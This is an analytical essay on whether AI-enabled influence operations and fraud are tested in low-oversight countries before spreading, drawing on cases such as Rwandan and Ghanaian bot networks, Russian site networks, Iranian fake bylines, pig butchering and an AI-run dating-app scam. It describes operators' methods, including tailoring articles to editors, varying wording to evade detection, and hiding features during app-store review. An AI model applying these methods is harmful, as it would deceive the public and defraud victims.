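Synthesia, a London company, turns customers' scripts into videos of digital presenters reading them. In January 2023, videos spread on social media in which its avatars urged support for Burkina Faso's military junta. A month later, two of its English-speaking avatars read cheerful reports about Venezuela's economy on a YouTube channel called House of News. Venezuelan state television also broadcast the reports.

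A pro-Chinese network used Synthesia avatars before either case, in late 2022, for an invented English-language outlet called Wolf News, according to Graphika, a company that analyses social media. One of its videos attacked the US government over gun violence. So although both later cases look like early trials in countries where the press is weak, the earliest known user of the three was making English-language videos about American politics. Nobody has linked the three users to one another, but they all had the same supplier. Since anyone can buy the avatars, the tactic may have reached Venezuela and Burkina Faso at about the same time without spreading from one to the other.

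There is also little sign that anyone perfected the tactic in Africa. OpenAI (2025) looked at the audience of Newstop Africa, a brand run by a Russian operation that used an AI newsreader on YouTube and TikTok. Each channel had about 1,900 followers. The 50 YouTube videos averaged 5,100 views, and OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had reshared them or cited them in the media. On X, the brand's main account had 172 followers in August 2025, and none of its posts seemed to have more than four retweets.

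### Rwanda, Ghana and the United States in 2024

Investigators found three networks on X in 2024 whose operators used language models to write political posts in bulk.

| Target | Accounts found | Active since | Made public | Delay | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda | at least 464 | January | June | about 5 months | Clemson University |
| Ghana | 171 | February | November | about 9 months | NewsGuard |
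| United States | at least 686 | March | October | about 7 months | Clemson University |

The Rwandan network supported President Paul Kagame and attacked his critics ahead of the July 2024 election. *Old Despots, New Tricks* (Wack, Linvill and Warren, 2024), a report from Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, described the network. It had produced more than 650,000 messages, according to *AI propaganda campaign in Rwanda has been pushing pro-Kagame messages* (2024), a Polity article by a researcher who works with the hub. OpenAI followed up Clemson's lead and linked the ChatGPT accounts to individuals in Rwanda, according to its *Rwandan election content* (2024).

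In Ghana, the accounts promoted the governing New Patriotic Party and its presidential candidate, Mahamudu Bawumia. Dimitriadis reported the network in *Ghana Becomes the Latest Nation Targeted With AI-generated Election Misinformation* for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. According to the AI Incident Database, the network started in February 2024, so it ran for most of the campaign before anyone reported it.

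DW's *AI-driven bot network trying to help Trump win US election* (2024) reports that the American accounts replied to real users' posts with AI-written text. Raw Story's *'For good and for evil'* reports that they published about 130,000 posts and that the activity began in March.

The networks in Rwanda and Ghana started before the one in the United States, which is consistent with the proving-ground claim. But the starts were only weeks apart, and nobody has reported an operator, prompt or server that the networks shared. Clemson's researchers studied both the Rwandan and the American network, so they were well placed to notice a link between those two.

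The Rwandan accounts were also more active, averaging about 1,400 messages each, while the American ones averaged about 190 and concentrated on replies. In a presidential election year, the American network backed Frank LaRose in Ohio's Republican primary for the Senate and Blake Masters in an Arizona primary for the House, according to RSN's *An AI-Powered Bot Army on X Spread Pro-Trump and Pro-GOP Propaganda*, a repost of an NBC News report. Darren Linvill, who led the study, told NBC that "bad actors are just learning how to do this now."

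The table shows that the American network lasted longer before exposure than the Rwandan one, which is surprising because the argument so far has assumed that investigators notice misuse sooner in closely watched settings. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, and they leave out every network that nobody found. But all three networks operated on X and were found by a handful of outside researchers, so the country may have mattered less than which network those researchers happened to study. Exposure also didn't always have consequences. Africa Confidential understood that X had taken no action against the Rwandan accounts when the findings came out.

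OpenAI later described another operation in Ghana, built around a brand called "Empowering Ghana". Its operators would, for instance, have ChatGPT write 30 short comments praising one of Bawumia's policies, then post them all from a single account. The website and accounts seem to have gone silent on 8 December 2024, the day after the election, which Rest of World's *Phony X accounts are meddling in Ghana's election* (2024) dates to 7 December. That timing fits operators working for a Ghanaian candidate, who had no reason to continue after the vote, better than operators practising for another country, who would have had reason to carry on or at least keep the accounts.

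Rwanda provides one piece of evidence that these networks move between countries. Forbidden Stories' *Rwanda Classified* follows an account named Ndagije_sam, which Clemson had identified as part of the network in June 2024. In February 2025, the account called on South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, to resign, and posted images generated by Grok, X's AI model, showing him and the Congolese president on top of piles of minerals. Other accounts posted one of these images at least five times in four days.

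An account from the old network appeared in a dispute with a second country, but the case does not amount to transfer. The network often used AI-made images, according to a comment quoted by Forbidden Stories, so there is no sign that the tactic had changed. Its operators were also still defending their own government wherever people criticised it. Rwanda and South Africa were on opposite sides of the war in eastern Congo, and the campaign had aimed at audiences in the region and in Europe from the beginning, according to Africa Confidential.

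### GoLaxy's route

The Chinese company GoLaxy is the closest match to the sequence that the claim predicts. In 2025 Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University used about 400 pages of its leaked documents to describe a system that collects people's posts, profiles their views and produces messages to match. Daepp and colleagues use this account to illustrate the extreme form of what they call "precision propaganda", in which an operator tailors content to a model of one person's opinions.

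According to the documents, GoLaxy worked on Hong Kong around the time of the 2020 national security law and then on Taiwan before the January 2024 election. It also compiled files on at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 American political figures and opinion leaders.

Hong Kong and Taiwan are two of Beijing's most important political concerns, so a company that sells to the Chinese state would start with them even if it had nothing to learn there. Working on Hong Kong first and Taiwan later fits the proving-ground idea very well, but it doesn't show that the company used Hong Kong as a proving ground. The work on Hong Kong also came more than two years before ChatGPT, and the underlying technology had changed so much by the time of the Taiwanese campaign that a better product is no sign of lessons from Hong Kong.

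The last step is also missing. Goldstein and Benson found files on Americans but no operation against them, and GoLaxy has denied running bot networks or profiling people psychologically. A company can also promise customers more in its documents than its engineers have built. Researchers looked for personalised messages in Taiwan's 2026 local campaign and found none. The leak would show transfer only if it contained something like a report on what failed in Hong Kong and a later design that fixed it.

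### Russian website networks and the order of languages

Two Russian website networks have added languages one after another, and the dates of their sites can show whether they began with the small languages.

CopyCop is a network of fake news sites that the security company Recorded Future described in May 2024. Its operators copied articles from real media and had a language model rewrite them with a political slant. Some articles still contained parts of the model's instructions, including a request for a conservative tone. The sites posed as American, British and French outlets, and the network added German ones for the federal election of February 2025. By September 2025, Recorded Future had found more than 200 further sites, some aimed at Canada, Armenia and Moldova. It had also found material in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili, which the network had not used before.

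CopyCop's proving ground, if it had one, was the United States. Schroeder and colleagues cite a study of DC Weekly, a site that posed as an American newspaper and belonged to the same Russian state-backed campaign. The site's switch to AI coincided with more articles and no detectable loss of credibility in a survey experiment. The operators therefore adopted AI in English for American readers well before they published anything in Swahili.

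Recorded Future found that by then CopyCop had also switched to its own copies of models based on Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta. These copies produced the Swahili text, and no AI company could observe their use. The network's method did change between the earlier and later countries, but it moved from large settings to small ones.

The Pravda network, unrelated to the Soviet newspaper, mostly republishes and machine-translates Russian state media and Telegram channels. VIGINUM, the French agency that investigates foreign digital interference, exposed it in February 2024 and traced it to a web company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The oldest sites carried local news for Russian and Ukrainian readers. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the operators added sites named after Ukrainian towns, and in June 2023 they opened sites in English, French, German, Polish and Spanish. They added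 most of the European Union's smaller languages in spring 2024, after VIGINUM's report, and then sites for dozens of countries on other continents.

In what is probably the best-documented transfer, operators added new languages to infrastructure they had built to target Ukrainian towns and used it on France and Germany. The towns were a main target in their own right because Russia was at war with Ukraine, and they were also nearby for a company in Crimea. The case therefore gives limited support to the proving-ground claim, even if Ukrainian towns count as a low-oversight setting. Within the European Union, the operators started with widely spoken languages and added smaller ones later.

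An Iranian network known as STORM-2035 moved in a similar direction. According to OpenAI's *Operation "STORM-2035"* (2024), it wrote long articles and short comments in English and Spanish about the American and British elections, and published them on five websites and through more than a dozen personas on X. The network returned after OpenAI banned it. According to OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025), it wrote about Irish, American, British and Venezuelan politics, using accounts that posed as residents of each country.

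Machine translation explains this order, because an operator who already has a network in English can add Danish for almost nothing and has no need to develop anything in Danish. This reverses the early-warning argument for monitoring, since Danish authorities had more to learn from VIGINUM's report on the French sites than French authorities had to learn from Denmark.

### Iran's invented reporters

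Small news outlets are another low-oversight setting, because few have staff to check who their contributors are. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* exposed an Iranian operation it called "Bogus Bylines". The operators had invented seven writers, most of them supposedly American, and placed almost 100 articles under their names.

Mina (2026), in *Iran's Borrowed Faces*, explains the procedure:

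1. The operators gave ChatGPT an English draft and a particular outlet's submission guidelines.
2. ChatGPT assessed the draft against the guidelines and suggested changes.
3. Once the operators had approved these, they asked for a covering email to the editor.

They also had ChatGPT write a professional biography for one of the seven, "Michael Harrison", and gave several of the writers social media profiles. An editor who searched for the name would find a biography, earlier articles and accounts that seemed to confirm each other.

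The articles ran from July 2025 to October 2026, and more of them appeared after war broke out between Iran and the United States. OpenAI called the roughly dozen outlets "small to medium", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). In the Washington Post's story, as carried by the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026), the figure is at least 20. One site, the London-based Middle East Monitor, published at least 21 articles by four of the invented writers, according to NBC News, as cited in NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

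The smallest known outlet is the Port St. Joe Star, a weekly in a Florida county of about 15,000 people. Its publisher received a column by "Ervin B. Hoskins" from PeaceVoice, a group that had sent him articles for years. He trusted the group, so he did not check the author. He seldom ran its columns because the area is conservative, but he found this one thoughtful and free of harsh attacks on Trump.

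Two companies had noticed parts of the operation before the Florida column appeared in September. The name Michael Harrison came up in March 2026, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign, and OpenAI had banned all the accounts by August, according to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026). Even after banning the accounts from ChatGPT, OpenAI could not stop finished articles from reaching editors who had heard nothing about the case.

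### A test, a target or a route to credibility

There is no sign that the operators moved up from small outlets to larger publications. If the small outlets were a test, they should have done so after measuring how the articles did and changing their approach. The column in the Florida weekly came 14 months after the first known article and was a step down from Middle East Monitor. The operators also posted comments, and their internal reports counted the views of the posts they had commented under. The comments themselves mostly drew a few likes, many from accounts the operators ran. OpenAI called the view counts misleading. They are useless for learning what works, but they make sense for a contractor who has to satisfy a customer, and OpenAI thought the operation looked like a commercial campaign for hire.

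One of the outlets that published the articles had nearly two million Facebook followers in August 2026, Iran Journal reports. OpenAI put the articles in Category 4 of the Breakout Scale and the comments in Category 2, so the articles spread beyond the operation's own accounts. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) treats the effect of such campaigns on public opinion as an open question.

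The operators preferred these outlets to a website of their own because the outlets lent them credibility. As Mina points out, publication gave an article under a false name the standing of an established outlet, and fact-checking would not have caught it because its arguments did not have to be false. Each published article also gave the invented writer a record, which made the next one easier to place. That record could in time have helped the operators place articles in a large newspaper, and perhaps it was meant to. Judging by what the operators did, though, the outlets were soft targets that accepted outside articles with little checking and had readers who trusted them.

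Other states have used the same method. A Chinese operation placed Spanish-language articles critical of the United States in Latin American news sites, some of them as sponsored content, according to Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025). In Africa, a Russian operation wrote commentary under the name of an invented academic. Microsoft's news portal MSN republished some of it, according to the Nigerian newspaper Vanguard. Nothing connects these operators to the Iranian one, and the method predates AI tools. In 2016 and 2017, the American magazine CounterPunch published articles by "Alice Donovan", a persona run by Russian military intelligence.

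Many operators want somebody else's audience, perhaps because AI does not supply one. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a batch of AI-written posts in which some drew tens of thousands of views and others almost none. The main difference seemed to be the popularity of the account that posted them. This counts against the proving-ground claim, because a popular account in Ghana or a friendly editor in Peru is of no use to an operator who moves on to Germany.

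A story planted by an influence operation can spread to another country even when the operation's tactics do not. OpenAI's October 2026 investigation also covered a Russian operation in Latin America, whose operators said in internal reports that they had impersonated a Peruvian education authority and got schools to hold events about Ukraine. The events featured Stepan Bandera, a wartime Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed many Poles. A Peruvian outlet reported on one such event, a Polish site picked it up, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested barring people who professed support for Bandera from entering Poland. NPR calls the operation the widest-reaching that OpenAI had yet found. The operators also took credit for events that were not their work, so their reports need checking, but the news stories and the politician's response are public. Nothing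 in this sequence resembles a trial in Peru of a tactic later used in Poland.

### What AI changed for operators

The interviews that Daepp and colleagues conducted in Taiwan and India help explain why operators might skip the small-country stage. The researchers spoke to 35 people in Taiwan around the January 2024 election and 37 in India just after the election that June. The fact-checkers, journalists and officials among them had expected deceptive deepfakes to be the main misuse of AI, but the researchers found relatively few. They sorted the portrayals of politicians by whether the use of AI was obvious or hidden and whether the portrayal was flattering or hostile.

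| | Obvious AI | Hidden AI |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering | "Soft fakes", such as a prime minister dancing to rap | "Auth fakes", such as a candidate's own speech dubbed into another language |
| Hostile | "Deep roasts", such as rivals pasted into a film scene | Deepfakes, such as a speech altered to add a scandalous remark |

According to the study, operators gained more in efficiency than in realism, since they could often make realistic fakes with older methods. AI made their work harder to detect, let them turn text into video, and let them work in languages they did not know.

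Detection got harder because a model can word the same message in many different ways. One Indian influencer said fact-checkers used to spot paid campaigns by their identical captions. Campaigns there still hired people to post, because labour was cheap, but used ChatGPT to vary the wording. The researchers call the result "AIPasta", after "copypasta", the older practice of pasting the same text everywhere. They cite an experiment in which people were more likely to take AIPasta for a genuine consensus. Video also helped operators, because most video platforms have no reverse search that fact-checkers could use to find the source.

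People in Taiwan used to recognise Chinese influence operations by mistakes in converting simplified characters to traditional ones. AI removes many of these mistakes. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, said that distortion now "scales across cultures". An operator with such tools can target several countries in one afternoon, so it has less reason to practise on one before moving to the next.

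The Taiwanese half of the study is weaker here because all the interviewees were defenders, such as fact-checkers, officials and researchers, who inferred what they said about foreign operators from the accounts they saw. The Indian half includes people who made the content, and they said that even with AI, a fake has to fit what local people already find plausible. Eve Chiu, who heads the Taiwan FactCheck Center, knew that a video of an American politician endorsing a Taiwanese party was false because a real endorsement would have caused an international outcry. Learning what Indians find plausible teaches an operator very little about what people in Taiwan find plausible.

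### Whether small languages are protected

A shortage of training data in small languages weakens both attackers' AI and defenders' tools, so it protects speakers of those languages only if it hinders attackers more. Some people hope that it does, because Latvians will notice if a model writes clumsy Latvian, while a foreign operator who can't read the language won't know that anything is wrong. The limits of AI in India's smaller languages lend this hope some support.

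A common argument is that attackers who lack local knowledge can hire people who have it. Schroeder and colleagues expect mixed teams of people and AI to come before fully automated networks. In these teams, local speakers would provide context, credibility and judgement, while models would translate messages and produce many varied versions of them.

An example with invented numbers shows how little the model has to contribute. Suppose that a helper needs 12 minutes to write a post, 3 minutes to correct a usable AI draft and 1 minute to throw out a useless one. If a share u of the drafts is usable, then each finished post takes

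3 + (1 − u)/u minutes

When half the drafts are usable, each post takes 4 minutes, so the helper produces three times as many posts as before. The advantage disappears only when nine drafts in ten are useless, so a model can be quite bad at a language and still be worth using.

Operators can also avoid the small language by posting in English. The network in Ghana used English hashtags, such as #ItIsPossible, and English is the country's official language. Radio can carry an English post to people who are offline, and it was the most widely used source of news across 38 African countries in a 2024–2025 survey that Schroeder and colleagues cite. A host who repeats an English rumour in a local language translates it for the operators, and may remove oddities that would have exposed it. But this dependence on local people also limits the danger, because a trusted host can decline to pass a rumour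 on.

AI models' weakness in small languages probably does protect against foreign operators who want to produce posts in volume without hiring anyone. It protects much less against people who already speak the language, like the individuals in Rwanda behind the pro-Kagame posts. The protection also shrinks as models improve at small languages.

Local helpers make a small country easier to attack, but not a better place to practise. The Russian operation in Latin America relied on local employees who didn't know whom they were working for. These employees produced most of the front organisation's original content, and their contacts and knowledge of local politics did much to make the front convincing. The Russians could not have used those contacts or that knowledge in Germany.

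## AI-assisted fraud and where it began

Fraudsters are less tied to one country than influence operators, because they can profit from victims anywhere. They also find out quickly whether a trick works, because they can see whether the payment arrives. This makes fraud a clearer test of the proving-ground claim than politics, where an operator may never learn whether anyone changed their vote.

A fraudster's expected gain from one attempt is roughly

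g × s − q × L

Here g is the average amount a successful scam brings in, s is the share of attempts that succeed, q is the chance that an attempt gets the fraudster caught, and L is the loss from being caught, such as banned accounts, a frozen transfer or a prison sentence. Low oversight makes q small, but a fraudster will consider the whole expression.

In an invented example, a successful scam brings in $10,000 from an American and $2,000 from a Latvian. One American in a thousand pays, so each attempt brings in $10 on average. Latvians have seen fewer such scams, so 1.5 in a thousand pay, for an average of $3. Being caught costs the gang $20,000, and the chance of being caught is 0.02% per attempt in the United States and 0.005% in Latvia. That risk lowers the average by $4 in the United States and $1 in Latvia, leaving $6 and $2. Americans are the better target even though the gang is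 four times as likely to be caught targeting them. The chance of being caught in the United States would have to double to 0.04% before Latvia became equally attractive.

A gang that needed practice could accept $2 per attempt in Latvia for a while, but practising on Americans would pay better.

### From Chinese victims to foreign ones

Pig butchering, the most costly AI-assisted fraud, began without AI. A scammer befriends or romances someone online over weeks or months, then talks them into a fake investment. The first reported cases appeared in China in 2018 and targeted Chinese victims, according to *China's Exploitation of Scam Centers in Southeast Asia* (2025), a report by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress. Chinese gangs had earlier made their money from casinos and online gambling, and many had moved to the Philippines, Cambodia,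 Laos and Myanmar to escape Chinese police. Chinese victims lost more than $500 million to pig butchering between January and August 2019.

The gangs therefore started at home, among people who spoke their language, and at first kept to that language when they expanded abroad. An early article by Mandy Zuo in the South China Morning Post cites a volunteer group's finding that the main victims outside China were Chinese nationals and ethnic Chinese in Southeast Asia, although more than a third were already non-Chinese people in North America and Asia.

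In 2021, China's highest court issued an opinion that defrauding residents of China from abroad was a crime. This made Chinese residents riskier targets, but the opinion's wording seemed to leave out foreign victims. *Protecting Americans from China-Linked Scam Centers* (2026) reports that gangs in Southeast Asia began switching to foreigners almost immediately, and that some adopted the motto "Chinese don't scam Chinese". The court closed the gap in July 2024, but prosecutors still struggle to build cases because foreign victims almost never report to Chinese police.

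In 2024, China reported a 30% fall in money lost to online scams, while American losses rose by about 40%. The gangs' hiring also suggests a shift toward Western targets, although the opposing national trends alone could be a coincidence. After Chinese-led crackdowns, gangs in Shwe Kokko, a scam hub on Myanmar's border with Thailand, began recruiting English speakers to defraud Americans and Europeans. Gangs in Laos used fake job advertisements to lure English-speaking Indians.

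This is good evidence of displacement. The tactic also transferred, since the same gangs took a changed version of it to other countries, but for these gangs it moved from a setting with more oversight to one with less. China could press neighbouring governments to raid compounds and hand over suspects. Americans noticed their losses, but few American officials could do much to a gang boss in Myanmar. Americans were the softer target as well as the richer one because the gangs were so unlikely to face consequences.

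### When AI arrived

Scammers were already switching to foreign victims before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Within weeks, security analysts saw scammers using it to write more convincing romantic personas. A Kenyan man whom traffickers had taken to KK Park, a compound in Myanmar, said he used it to pose as a cattle rancher in Texas and a soybean farmer in Alabama. It supplied local expressions and plausible answers to detailed questions. AI helped him most with distant victims from a different culture, who were also rich.

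Sellers began marketing face-swapping software to the compounds. The software puts another person's face on the user during a video call. One Chinese-language advertisement offered round-the-clock support and "door-to-door delivery" throughout Cambodia. It also claimed more than 1,000 compounds as customers, though the seller had an incentive to inflate that number.

In July 2026, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) reported that gangs use AI translation to target victims in many languages at once and can fake voices and faces during live calls, according to Fortune's *U.N. reports Southeast Asia’s criminal networks are using tech* (2026), an Associated Press story. Yet gangs still recruit people for their language skills. Koroleva (2026), in *UN Report Details Southeast Asia’s Interconnected Criminal Economy*, writes that recent job advertisements asked for German, Polish, Dutch, Spanish,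 Italian, French, Swedish, Norwegian and English. Swedish and Norwegian have few speakers, but they are among the richest in the world. If gangs chose markets for weak moderation, they would be more likely to add languages such as Latvian or Maltese.

Loss estimates are a poor guide to how fast all this has grown, because each one counts something different.

| Period | What the estimate covers | Loss |
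|---|---|---|
| January–August 2019 | Pig butchering, victims in China | More than $500 million |
| 2023 | All scams, victims in East and Southeast Asia | $18–37 billion |
| 2024 | Scams run from Southeast Asia, American victims | At least $10 billion |
| 2025 | All scams, victims in East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand | $88.3–114.1 billion |

The 2023 figure comes from UNODC (2024) and the 2025 figure from its latest report, which adds two rich countries. That addition must account for part of the apparent jump. The American estimate, from the US Treasury, is twice the "very conservative" $5 billion that the commission had given for the same year.

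AI's share of these losses is unknown. UNODC's 2024 report noted a 600% rise in deepfake-related content connected to crime, but such content includes advertisements and chatter, so it can grow much faster than the number of victims. The compounds still traffic workers on a vast scale, and so far they have mostly used AI to make human scammers more effective.

### A testing ground for gangs

UNODC said Southeast Asia had become "a key testing ground for transnational criminal networks" that wanted more influence and new lines of business, as quoted in JURIST's *UNODC report reveals Asian crime syndicates exploit advanced tech* (2024).

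Whether this supports the claim depends on which setting is meant, where the scammers work or where the victims live. The scam compounds grew in border zones where armed groups or corrupt officials protected them. The gangs learned there how to run fraud on an industrial scale, using trafficked labour, bought-in software and specialist money launderers. They have since set up in other places with weak or corrupt governments, including West Africa and some Pacific islands. By March 2025, about 26% of the people trafficked to scam centres were going to compounds outside Southeast Asia.

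The gangs developed their business model under low oversight and exported it mainly to other places with little oversight. They used it on victims in China and later in rich countries. A sentinel team watching scam victims in Cambodia would have learned little about the scams that would later reach Texas, but it could have seen the demand for English and, later, Swedish speakers in the compounds' job advertisements.

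Enforcement explains part of the spread. Benedikt Hofmann of UNODC, quoted in Scoop's *Cyberfraud in the Mekong reaches inflection point, UNODC reveals*, attributed it to both ordinary growth and hedging against more disruption in Southeast Asia. When police in the region raided large compounds, gangs split into smaller groups and moved into villas, where the Cambodian authorities have more trouble finding them. UNODC analyst Seong Jae Shin said, "They were destroyed, but none of the operations stopped."

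Some scammers have returned home to China, where courts often give low-level offenders short sentences. After leaving prison with a criminal record and few other skills, some have opened small operations in flats and offices. Many of these target only foreigners. Police in Jiangxi province arrested four men who had been defrauding Japanese men from an apartment. The commission knows of at least 40 such court cases, which it believes are a small fraction of the total. Even under one of the world's most intrusive police forces, a fraudster in Jiangxi is fairly safe if the victims live in a country whose complaints never reach the police there.

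### Faked video calls

In April 2023, a fraudster used AI to imitate a friend's face and voice in a WeChat video call to Guo, a man from the Chinese city of Fuzhou. The caller offered to send Guo money first and asked him to pass it on to a company account. Guo thought he recognised his friend, so he sent 4.3 million yuan (about $610,000). Police in Baotou, where the receiving account was, got the bank to stop about 3.37 million yuan, but the remaining 931,600 had already gone, according to China Daily's *Police warn of AI fraud after man duped by 'friend'*.

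Nine months later, in January 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong was fooled by a video conference in which the company's finance chief and several colleagues were all fakes. The employee made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (about $25.6 million), roughly 42 times what Guo had sent.

Nobody has publicly linked the group behind the small theft in a northern Chinese city to the one behind the enormous theft that followed in the financial centre of Hong Kong, though the first can look like a rehearsal for the second. Their methods also differed. Guo's caller talked to him one to one, while Hong Kong police believed that the fraudsters there had prepared their footage in advance from public recordings, so the second group had little to learn from the first about staging a meeting.

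Guo's case also had precedents. Yicai Global (2023) reported that the sum was the largest stolen in China in this way so far, which implies that there were smaller cases before it. In 2019, a caller using a cloned voice impersonated the chief executive of a German parent company and persuaded the head of its British energy subsidiary to send €220,000 to a supposed supplier in Hungary.

China was not a low-oversight setting for this kind of fraud either. The Star's *‘Deepfake’ scam in China fans worries over AI-driven fraud* (2023) reports that the country had adopted new rules on deepfakes that January, amid a rise in AI-driven fraud. The police and the bank saved 78% of Guo's money. That response, followed by a public briefing, may be one reason his case is so well known, while a similar theft in a country with slower banks might not be.

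### Face scans in Thailand and Vietnam

In 2023, Thailand's central bank told banks to require a face check for mobile transfers above 50,000 baht (about $1,400) to stop thieves who had stolen a customer's password. In February 2024, the security company Group-IB described phone malware it named GoldPickaxe, which collected what a thief would need to get past the new check.

The thieves posed as government officials on a messaging app and persuaded people to install what looked like an official app. One version posed as a pension app. The app asked victims to record a video of their face and photograph their identity card, and it could also intercept text messages. With this material, the thieves could use face-swapping software to imitate the victim and log in to the bank from their own phones. Group-IB attributed the malware to a Chinese-speaking group that had already been attacking bank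 customers in Vietnam. A Vietnamese victim lost about $40,000 after a similar request for a face scan. Vietnam's central bank was preparing to introduce face checks at the time.

In this case, a new defence prompted the tactic. Thieves have no reason to collect face scans where a password is enough, so the malware appeared in countries that had tightened their security or were about to. Thailand had better bank security than many richer countries that still relied on codes sent by text message.

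Knowing where AI-assisted fraud began might still give early warning, though for a different reason from the one in the proving-ground claim. If another country introduces face checks, thieves can use a tool already developed elsewhere. Its banks would therefore learn more from countries that adopted face checks earlier than from countries with little oversight.

### Where Taiwan's scam advertisements went

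The best evidence on displacement comes from internal documents showing what happened when Taiwan forced Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to check who its advertisers were. Reuters described the documents in a December 2025 investigation, republished by Carrier Management (2025).

Taiwan passed a law in 2023 that required platforms to verify advertisers of financial products. Meta asked for more time, and its progress did not satisfy the regulators. In 2024 they extended the requirement to all advertisers and threatened a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam advertisement. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's profit in Taiwan, and Meta complied as a result. The staff also estimated that about 18% of Meta's advertising there, worth $342 million a year, had broken at least one of its rules on false advertising or banned products.

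In Meta's tests, verification immediately cut scam advertisements by as much as 29% in the markets that required it, which included Taiwan and Singapore. But the company recovered much of the lost revenue because the same advertisements kept running elsewhere. Staff wrote in March 2025 that revenue had been "redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries" and that harm would shift in the same way.

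The fraudsters did not have to do anything for their spending to shift to other countries. Meta lets an advertiser choose several countries for one campaign, and its software decides who sees the advertisement. Suppose a scammer spends $100 a day across Taiwan and three other countries, $25 in each. If Meta blocks the advertisement in Taiwan and the software spreads the same budget evenly across the other three, each gets about $33, a third more than before. Regulators there see more fraud even though their own laws have not changed.

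Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, replied that verification was "not a silver bullet" and worked best alongside other measures. He denied that the company had tried to stall or weaken regulation. He also said that user reports of scams had halved over the past year, and that Meta had reduced overall scam activity by setting targets for the countries where it was greatest. This reply addresses the charge that Meta neglects scams better than it addresses the finding about Taiwan, because scams can fall worldwide even while a rule in one country pushes some of them into another.

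Taiwan's government reported much larger reductions than Meta measured in its tests, at 96% for investment scam advertisements and 94% for those that impersonated someone. The figures are compatible, since the government measured two kinds of scam over about a year in which it also introduced AI scanning and a portal for public complaints. Fraud fell in Taiwan by both the government's figures and Meta's, which meets the first check for displacement.

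The documents that Reuters described do not show how much of the harm moved to other countries, or which ones. The "remaining target countries" were the others each advertiser had already chosen, so they could have included the United States as easily as Latvia. The advertisements had run in several countries from the start, so the scams were not perfected in Taiwan and then taken abroad.

Taiwan, with 23 million people, is a small market for Meta, yet its law gave it more protection than many larger countries had. In October 2024, Meta executives proposed to concentrate on countries where they feared regulatory action soon, according to the Reuters articles collected in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Stone disputed that Meta acts only under pressure. If the plan is a fair guide, a country's protection depends more on a determined regulator than on its size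 or language.

The same documents suggest that Meta's public library of advertisements, which outsiders use to compare countries, may be unreliable. Japanese officials were searching it for scams. Meta's staff found out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan searched for, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the fraudulent results. They wrote of making such material "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists", and the company later used the method in other markets. Stone said this was not misleading, because deleting a scam from the library also removes it from the platform. But the method could make the library look free of scams in the countries whose regulators search it most, even if scams that use other words are still running there.

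### The precedent of chip cards

Payment cards went through something similar twenty years earlier. The data on a magnetic stripe doesn't change, so a thief who copies it can make a working duplicate. A chip produces a new code for each purchase, which makes a copied stripe useless in a shop that requires the chip. Britain moved to chip cards with PINs between 2004 and 2006.

According to APACS, then the British payments industry's trade body, fraud losses on British cards in British shops fell from about £219 million in 2004 to £73 million in 2007. Losses abroad rose from about £93 million to £208 million over the same period, as thieves used copied British cards in countries where shops still read the magnetic stripe. Losses from fraud by phone, post and internet nearly doubled, to about £291 million, though some of that rise reflects the growth of online shopping.

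The United States was among the last rich countries to switch to chip cards. Its card companies gave shops a strong reason to switch only in October 2015, when they made whichever side had not adopted chips bear the cost of counterfeit fraud. By March 2019, according to Visa, such fraud had fallen 87% at American shops with chip terminals. Before the switch, the country had been an easy target for counterfeit fraud, despite its excellent police and many financial journalists, because its cards relied on magnetic stripes.

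This and the Taiwanese case support the suspicion that fraud moves more readily than burglary. In both cases, fraud moved towards places that lacked a particular control, which are not necessarily places where few people are watching.

### Straight to the rich markets

Many fraudsters skip small markets. In July 2025, a Florida woman named Sharon got a call from someone who sounded like her daughter, sobbing, and said she needed $15,000 for bail after a car accident. The voice was an AI clone, probably made from clips on social media. This scam works in any language that cloning software can handle, but few countries have as many people with $15,000 at hand as the United States.

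The largest recent case was also aimed at Americans. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a Chinese app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and promised users that everyone on them was human. About three quarters of the profiles were personas run by Claude, Anthropic's AI model. During two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people, an average of up to 94 per person.

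Matches and messages used up a quota, which users had to buy coins to refill. The personas moved through a fixed sequence of conversational stages, never admitted to being automated, and deflected requests for photos or video calls. In case users became suspicious, the studio had mixed in real people, whom it paid for each message, video call or social media follow. A weaker AI model from another company suggested three replies at a time for these workers to choose from.

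The studio dealt with oversight by deceiving the people who checked its apps. One component of the software became active only while Apple or Google was reviewing an app, and the studio could hide the feature that sent payments to outside processors. It also used different internal names in each app's code to make it harder for the stores to connect the apps. Because there were more than 20 of them, losing one would have done the studio little harm.

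The studio was also learning from its main target, thousands of paying Americans. Its software recorded which users had begun to suspect that they were talking to a bot, which is the information a trial in a small country would have to provide. Anthropic banned the accounts but gives no figure for the users' losses.

OpenAI's published scam cases are more mixed, as a comparison by victims' country shows.

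| Operation | Victims | How it reached them | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dating apps (Anthropic, September 2026) | Americans | App stores | At least 25,000 people in two weeks |
| Golf-themed investment scam (OpenAI, February 2025) | Often American men in their 40s with medical jobs | Replies to their social media posts | Not given |
| "Date Bait" (OpenAI, February 2026) | Indonesian men | Paid social media advertisements | Perhaps hundreds of targets at a time |
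| "False Witness" (OpenAI, February 2026) | Probably Americans | Posts and advertisements for fake law firms | Thousands of dollars from some victims |

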